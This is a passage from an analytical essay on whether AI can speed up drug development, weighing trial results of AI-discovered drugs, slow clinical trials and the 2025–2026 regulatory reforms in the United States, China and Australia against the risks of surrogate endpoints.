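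More data may not solve the problem. The same experiment can give different results in two laboratories, and data from different cells or doses may look comparable when they aren't. According to This Week in Cheminformatics' *thirty three*, Bender and colleagues found that four common datasets on how the body absorbs and processes drugs share only 0.1% of their compounds. So little overlap makes it hard to train an AI to balance several properties at once. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog *In the Pipeline*, is even more doubtful, writing in his post on the paper that researchers don't know how to clean up and categorize such data for AI, and "we don't even know if it can be".

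Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the company insitro, thinks the biggest gap is in knowledge of disease. She divides the work into finding a mechanism that drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it and finding the patients it helps. AI has made most of its visible progress on the second task. Insitro describes the result as "better keys" for the "wrong locks". The company uses AI to look for disease mechanisms, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

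Koller also argues that AI improves fastest when its predictions can be checked quickly. A program that writes code can run the code at once, and chemists can measure within days how tightly a molecule binds, but finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years. Deep Phenotype estimates that treating and following patients takes 54 of the 108 months between choosing a candidate and launching it.

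The gap in laboratory data is also very large. People have about 19,400 protein-coding genes, and one atlas lists 475 types of human cell. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take about nine million experiments. So far, researchers have tested roughly 10,000 changes in fewer than 100 kinds of cell, most of them laboratory cell lines. Koller doesn't think researchers need to fill the whole gap, because a good model of one disease would be enough to work on that disease.

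She may overstate how often drugs fail because of the target. A drug can also fail to show a benefit because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, or because the trial was too small or used the wrong dose. Nobody has measured how common each cause is. If poor delivery to tissues causes many of these failures, AI that designs better molecules could prevent some of them without new knowledge of disease.

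### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The best-known evidence comes from a Boston Consulting Group analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). It put the success rate of AI-discovered drugs at 80–90% in Phase I, well above the usual rate of roughly half, and at about 40% in Phase II, close to the industry average. The Phase I figure covers about two dozen molecules, according to ProMarket, and the Phase II figure only about ten.

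A lasting rise in the Phase I pass rate from the historical 54% to 85% would increase the overall probability of success from 11.7% to 18.4% if later pass rates stayed the same. They might fall, because some of the extra drugs that pass Phase I could fail later. The high Phase I rate suggests that AI is good at making usable molecules, which Scannell and Koller already accept.

The Phase II result is too uncertain to support either side. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have left the usual rate of about 35% unchanged or doubled it.

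Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the most informative drug so far because AI helped find both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

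This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each group had only about 18 people. By the formula in the previous section, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting only an effect of at least about 0.93 standard deviations, which is very large. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. A Phase III trial began dosing in September 2026 and will treat about 320 patients in China for a year. Its main results are due around October 2029.

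Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics, is closer to approval. In two Phase III trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. The FDA should decide in the first quarter of 2027. If approved, it could be called the first AI-discovered drug, but Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified this one in 2020. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, notes that the drug acts on a target that other researchers had already validated. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for the value of a well-understood target than for AI's ability to find new ones.

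Recursion used automated analysis of cell images to choose REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain. The drug appeared safe in Phase II and early scans hinted at a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. Recursion has also stopped developing REC-2282 and REC-3964, according to *When Innovation Becomes Narrative*. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial, as Bilodeau reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

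REC-994 fits Scannell's argument well, since a change in how cells looked did not predict a benefit in patients. But about nine in ten conventional drugs that enter trials also fail, so a list of failures can't show whether AI-discovered drugs do better or worse.

The evidence for faster discovery is stronger. Insilico says it took less than 30 months to go from searching for a target to the first human trial of rentosertib, compared with 66 months in the historical baseline. That saved about three years but had no bearing on whether the drug would work. Nimbus and its partner Schrödinger started work on zasocitinib around 2016 and took about four years to find the compound, only slightly less than the four and a half years in the baseline.

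Faster discovery could still produce more medicines by sending more candidates into trials. Companies can run more trials if they have the money and patients, so *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) slightly overstates the limit when it compares faster discovery to putting faster cars in the queue for a single toll booth. At the average costs and success rates reported by DiMasi and colleagues, trials for another 100 drugs entering Phase I would cost about $11.4 billion and yield about 12 approvals. Each approved drug would still cost almost as much to develop as before.

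### Whether newer AI changes the picture

Optimists can reply that these drugs came from older AI. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Recursion chose REC-994 earlier. Today's systems are much more capable, and a poor record for early tools does not mean later ones will fail.

This is a fair objection to treating the current record as a verdict on AI, but it isn't evidence that newer systems predict results in patients any better. Progress in designing molecules may not carry over to predicting those results, because the two tasks depend on different data. In *Uneven Frontiers*, even the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) expects prediction to improve first where data are plentiful and feedback is quick, and later where biology varies more.

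The reply is also hard to test. On the baseline timetable, a drug that enters Phase I at the end of 2026 will finish Phase II around the end of 2030. By then, the AI that designed it will be out of date too, and optimists could make the same reply.

Newer AI might instead improve predictive validity directly, for example by finding patterns in patients' data that predict who will benefit from a drug. Scannell allows for this, since he counts AI among the tests companies use to choose drug candidates. An AI would still need reliable results from people to learn which patterns matter, and early human trials are one of the few ways to get them.

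## The case that trials and regulation set the pace

If AI needs trial results to get better at predicting how drugs affect people, slow trials hold back the quality of new drugs as well as their delivery. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who co-founded the advocacy project Clinical Trial Abundance, makes this argument in her 2026 reply to Amodei.

### Why good drugs still take years to test

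Teslo separates a drug's chance of success from the speed of its trial. AI might improve the chance of success, but researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy the regulator, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for results. She therefore rejects Amodei's suggestion that trials could take a year once drugs are good enough. She overstates the separation a little, since a trial of a more effective drug needs fewer patients, but she is right that being confident in a drug doesn't make its effects appear sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that Fiona Marshall, Novartis's head of biomedical research, thinks AI could eventually cut five years from discovery but doesn't expect it to bypass human safety trials.

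Teslo also distinguishes Phase III trials, which mostly confirm that a drug works, from earlier trials, which also show researchers how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Most AI systems for drug development are trained on data from cells and animals, so she doubts that they can predict patients' responses with near certainty until they have much more human data. But she doesn't estimate how much more they would need, and a typical early trial enrolls only a few dozen people.

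Trials are slow for several reasons, and a reform that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

| Cause of delay | Examples | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Waiting for fractures, relapses or deaths, and for slow side effects | Reliable surrogate endpoints; in some trials, much stronger drugs |
| Operations | Hospital contracts, site preparation, recruitment | Standard contracts, fewer and larger sites, software that finds eligible patients |
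| Rules | Permission to start, ethics review, laboratory data and the number of trials required | Clearer requirements, a single ethics review, approval based on one large trial |

### Osteoporosis as a test case

Osteoporosis, a bone-weakening disease that mostly affects women after menopause, allows a rough test of whether good prediction is enough. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as these women do and respond similarly to drugs. According to Teslo, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

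She blames the clinical endpoint, because companies have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are uncommon even in people at high risk. These Phase III trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Dividing by the success rate gives $600 million to $1.2 billion for each successful trial program. The same calculation with the average Phase III cost from DiMasi and colleagues gives about $440 million. A high success rate therefore does not make up for the size of the trials.

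The numbers follow from how rare fractures are. Suppose 2% of patients on an existing treatment break a bone each year, and a new drug would cut that rate by a fifth. As in the earlier cancer example, a trial needs about 631 events, in this case fractures, to detect that effect. With 12,000 patients divided equally between the two treatments, about 216 would have a fracture each year, so the trial would take almost three years after enrollment. If the drug halved the fracture rate, the trial would need only 66 fractures and would reach that number in under five months. Amodei's argument works here in principle, but a new drug would have to halve the fracture rate achieved by existing ones, and bone changes slowly.

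Osteoporosis fits Scannell's account too, because several good drugs for it are now cheap generics. Proving a small improvement over an effective older drug takes a huge trial, so trial costs and competition from generics reinforce each other. The case shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee investment, but not how much of the shortage comes from trials alone.

Broader evidence comes from cancer. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied how trial length affects what companies develop. Companies usually file patents before trials begin, so each extra year of testing leaves them one less year to sell the drug without competition. The FDA accepts short-term surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers, compared with about half in solid tumors. Teslo reports that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment.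 The economists estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

Blood cancers also differ from solid tumors in other ways that may make them more attractive to study, such as being easy to sample. The economists partly addressed this by looking at publicly funded trials, whose sponsors care less about patents. Those trials were less concentrated on patients whose outcomes come quickly, which suggests that commercial incentives explain part of the pattern.

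A surrogate endpoint could increase investment in osteoporosis drugs. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get the FDA to accept bone density in place of fractures, and the agency did so in late 2025. Teslo attributes the delay to practical obstacles rather than the science: different companies held the trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit every competitor, and the FDA's process was long and opaque. If using bone density shortened trials by two years, and the cancer estimates applied to osteoporosis, investment would rise by 14% to 51%. AI could help find and test surrogate endpoints, but only if companies shared their data.

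### What happens when candidates become plentiful

The economist Tyler Cowen applies a similar argument to the whole economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI becomes more productive. He writes that if AI produced ten times as many good drug ideas, the rate of approval would limit progress until the FDA improved. He thinks slow organizations and reluctant workers will hold AI back in many industries, with or without regulation.

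Cowen's logic is sound, but his example puts too much weight on the FDA. If the number of ideas rose tenfold, trials would run short of patients and money long before the agency's reviewers were overwhelmed. The example works better if "approval" includes producing all the evidence that the FDA requires.

Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who believes in AI drug discovery, predicted in October 2026 that the industry's productivity will get worse for three to five years before it improves. AI models learn from known biology, so they work best on targets that researchers already understand. As Pearlman summarizes Booth's argument, AI will therefore send even more candidates toward crowded targets. Booth counts more than 100 programs worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. He expects shortages of toxicology testing and manufacturing capacity, competition for trial patients,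 and many drugs that fail to beat existing treatments.

If 100 programs for a single target each ran one trial with 350 patients, they would need 35,000 volunteers. Companies can pay for more trial sites, but they can't increase the number of people who have the disease. Booth acknowledges that patients may still benefit, because the best drug could emerge from a crowded field even if most investors lose money.

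Approvals have so far stayed flat even as the pipeline has grown. a16z also regards clinical development as "the binding constraint", though it has a financial interest as an investor in the field. Flat approvals fit Booth's argument, but also Scannell's, since a larger pipeline of drugs that don't work would produce the same result.

### China and Australia

China and Australia start early trials faster than the United States. Most of the table's figures come from US officials, who want to justify reforms at home. Several are from *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan by the US health department (HHS) to speed up trials. The average preparation times come from Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, as quoted in Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). The Phase I durations come from the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026).

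| Step | United States | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official review before Phase I | 30 days | 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs | As little as 21–28 days, mostly for ethics review |
| From requesting advice to permission | About 380 days on average | About 220 days on average | – |
| Start-up | Ethics review and contracts can add up to 13 months | Applicants must commit to starting within 12 weeks | Under 70 days from submitting the final trial plan |
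| Phase I itself | Up to two years | Nine months | – |

The official review does not explain China's lead, since the Chinese regulator's deadline is no shorter than the FDA's. Companies lose more time preparing the application than waiting for the review. HHS says the FDA hasn't explained clearly what it needs for Phase I, so companies run unnecessary studies as a precaution. The FDA believes clearer requirements could save 6 to 12 months, enough to close the average gap of 160 days. That is a forecast by the agency making the change, but it implies unclear rules could account for much of the gap before permission.

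Regulation matters less once a trial has permission to start. Each hospital still has to agree a budget and a contract, which can take months. The US National Cancer Institute recommends that sites take no more than 90 days to get ready, but HHS cites data showing that they take well over 160. Companies also delay their own trials by changing the plans, and one HHS study found that 45% of those changes were at least partly avoidable.

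A Phase I trial can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China, so the gap could be as long as 15 months, but this compares a slow American trial with what seems to be an ordinary Chinese one. China's advantages include a population of 1.4 billion and very large hospitals, which let companies recruit from fewer sites. Nature Biotechnology (2026) describes China's early testing as cheap as well as fast. The Chinese government also funds biotechnology as a national priority. In some fields, such as gene therapy, doctors there can start trials with less oversight, although HHS acknowledges that this weakens quality control. None of these figures separates the effects of patient numbers, costs and state support, so an American regulator can't use them to work out how much of China's speed it could copy.

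China's speed has attracted many clinical trials. It registered more than 7,100 trials in 2024, or 39% of the world total, and passed the United States in Phase I trials in 2021. Makary said China had started four times as many Phase I trials as the United States since at least 2024. These counts don't measure the trials' size or quality.

Australia is a better test of how rules affect speed because it has neither a huge population nor China's industrial policy. An ethics committee at a hospital or research institute reviews most early trials, and the company then notifies the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. Teslo says sites there can begin dosing about twice as fast as in the United States, although she bases this on informal interviews with industry leaders. Australia also refunds up to 43.5% of small companies' eligible research spending through the tax system,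 which helps explain why companies go there but not how quickly they can start.

Starting trials earlier matters most if companies use what they learn from one trial to design the next. Suppose a team spends a year preparing each early trial and a year running it. Cutting the preparation by eight months, to four, would let it complete three rounds in four years instead of two. Saving eight months once would shorten a single drug's 162-month path by only 5%.

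Some drugs that entered human trials quickly have gone on to win approval. The Chinese company BeiGene first gave its cancer drug zanubrutinib to patients in Australia in 2014, ran later trials in China and elsewhere, and won FDA approval in November 2019. That took about five years, compared with a historical baseline of eight. But the FDA accepted tumor shrinkage as a surrogate endpoint, which probably saved more time than the quick start. China's own regulator approved 48 drugs in its innovative medicine class in 2024, up from 21 in 2022, although greater investment and earlier reforms also contributed.

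Faster trials abroad don't guarantee approval in the United States. In 2022 the FDA rejected Eli Lilly and Innovent's lung cancer drug sintilimab because its main trial had enrolled patients only in China and had not compared it with the treatment American patients would normally get. HHS cites a projection that drugs from Chinese companies will make up 35% of FDA approvals by 2040 if current trends continue. For now, the evidence that China starts trials faster is much stronger than the evidence that doing so produces more medicines that work.

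### What regulators have changed

Regulators have written new rules about AI, but these are mostly separate from the rules that determine how long trials take. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how companies should show that an AI model is credible enough to support a regulatory decision. A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then judges the risk, based on how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a mistake would be, and collects evidence in proportion to that risk. For example, a company would need strong evidence if it relied on a model alone to decide which patients could safely go home after taking a drug with potentially life-threatening side effects.

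The guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs or to save time on tasks such as drafting documents, so it adds no burden to most of the work behind AI-discovered drugs. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, including good data records, a clearly defined purpose and monitoring over time. The principles may make companies more confident about using AI, but they don't reduce the number of patients or the length of follow-up that a trial needs.

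In 2025 the EMA also accepted AIM-NASH, software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of a fatty liver disease. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, and more consistent scoring can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Like digital twins, the software makes trials more efficient without changing the standard of proof.

The FDA went further on trial start-up on September 15, 2026, when it launched a pilot that pairs companies with research institutions to prepare Phase I applications (FDA, 2026). Companies normally submit everything at once. In the pilot, the agency reviews each part as it is finished, so companies can fix problems before the 30-day review period starts. Hospitals may also carry out ethics review and site preparation at the same time. Applications to join the pilot closed on October 30, so it is too early to know whether it saves time.

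The FDA has also specified which manufacturing data it needs before Phase I. Some companies had submitted more than six months of drug stability data when they needed only enough to cover the trial. A September rule recognizes alternatives to animal tests without changing the standard of evidence. The agency is also trying out receiving trial results as they come in, starting with two cancer trials, according to Mondaq's *FDA makes moves to modernize drug development clinical trial paradigm*.

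Some harder changes will take longer. A single ethics board for company trials at several hospitals would remove duplicate reviews. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted in June that this change needs formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. Contract delays are mostly for hospitals and companies to solve.

Only one of the main measures directly concerns how much proof a drug needs. The FDA has traditionally expected two trials, but its revised draft guidance clarifies when companies can win approval with one rigorous trial plus other confirmatory evidence. Downing and colleagues (2014) found that the FDA had already relied on a single pivotal trial for more than a third of the uses it approved for new drugs between 2005 and 2012.

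If every drug now needed two Phase III trials of equal cost and the FDA dropped one, the change would save about $230 million per approval, or 16% of the cash cost, based on figures from DiMasi and colleagues. The true saving would be smaller, since many drugs already need only one trial. The reform would mainly reduce costs. It would save little time, because companies often run the two trials at once.

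### What weaker evidence can miss

A second trial protects against luck. A useless drug has a one-in-40 chance of appearing to work in one properly run trial, but only a one-in-1,600 chance in two independent trials. Good confirmatory evidence can provide part of the protection a second trial would, but how much depends on its quality and is harder to calculate.

Surrogate endpoints can fail more badly because the measurement may improve while patients get worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were linked to sudden death. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported a trial that compared these two drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as expected, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, more than double the death rate on the placebo, where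 26 of 743 died.

Bone density has misled researchers too. Riggs and colleagues (1990) gave sodium fluoride or a placebo to 202 women with osteoporosis for four years. Fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35% but didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women taking it had three times as many fractures elsewhere. Later trials of other drugs gave the FDA better reasons to trust bone density as a surrogate, but a drug that changes bone in a new way could still increase density without preventing fractures. Drugs with new mechanisms are among the most valuable things AI might find, but existing surrogates are least reliable for them.

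Large trials also find harms that no surrogate endpoint would reveal. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib increased bone density and reduced fractures, but the company abandoned it in 2016 because a trial of about 16,000 women had shown a higher risk of stroke. A two-year bone density trial with a few hundred patients would probably have missed that risk. Patients could get drugs sooner if the FDA approved them earlier and required companies to keep monitoring for harms, but some patients would be harmed before anyone discovered the risk.
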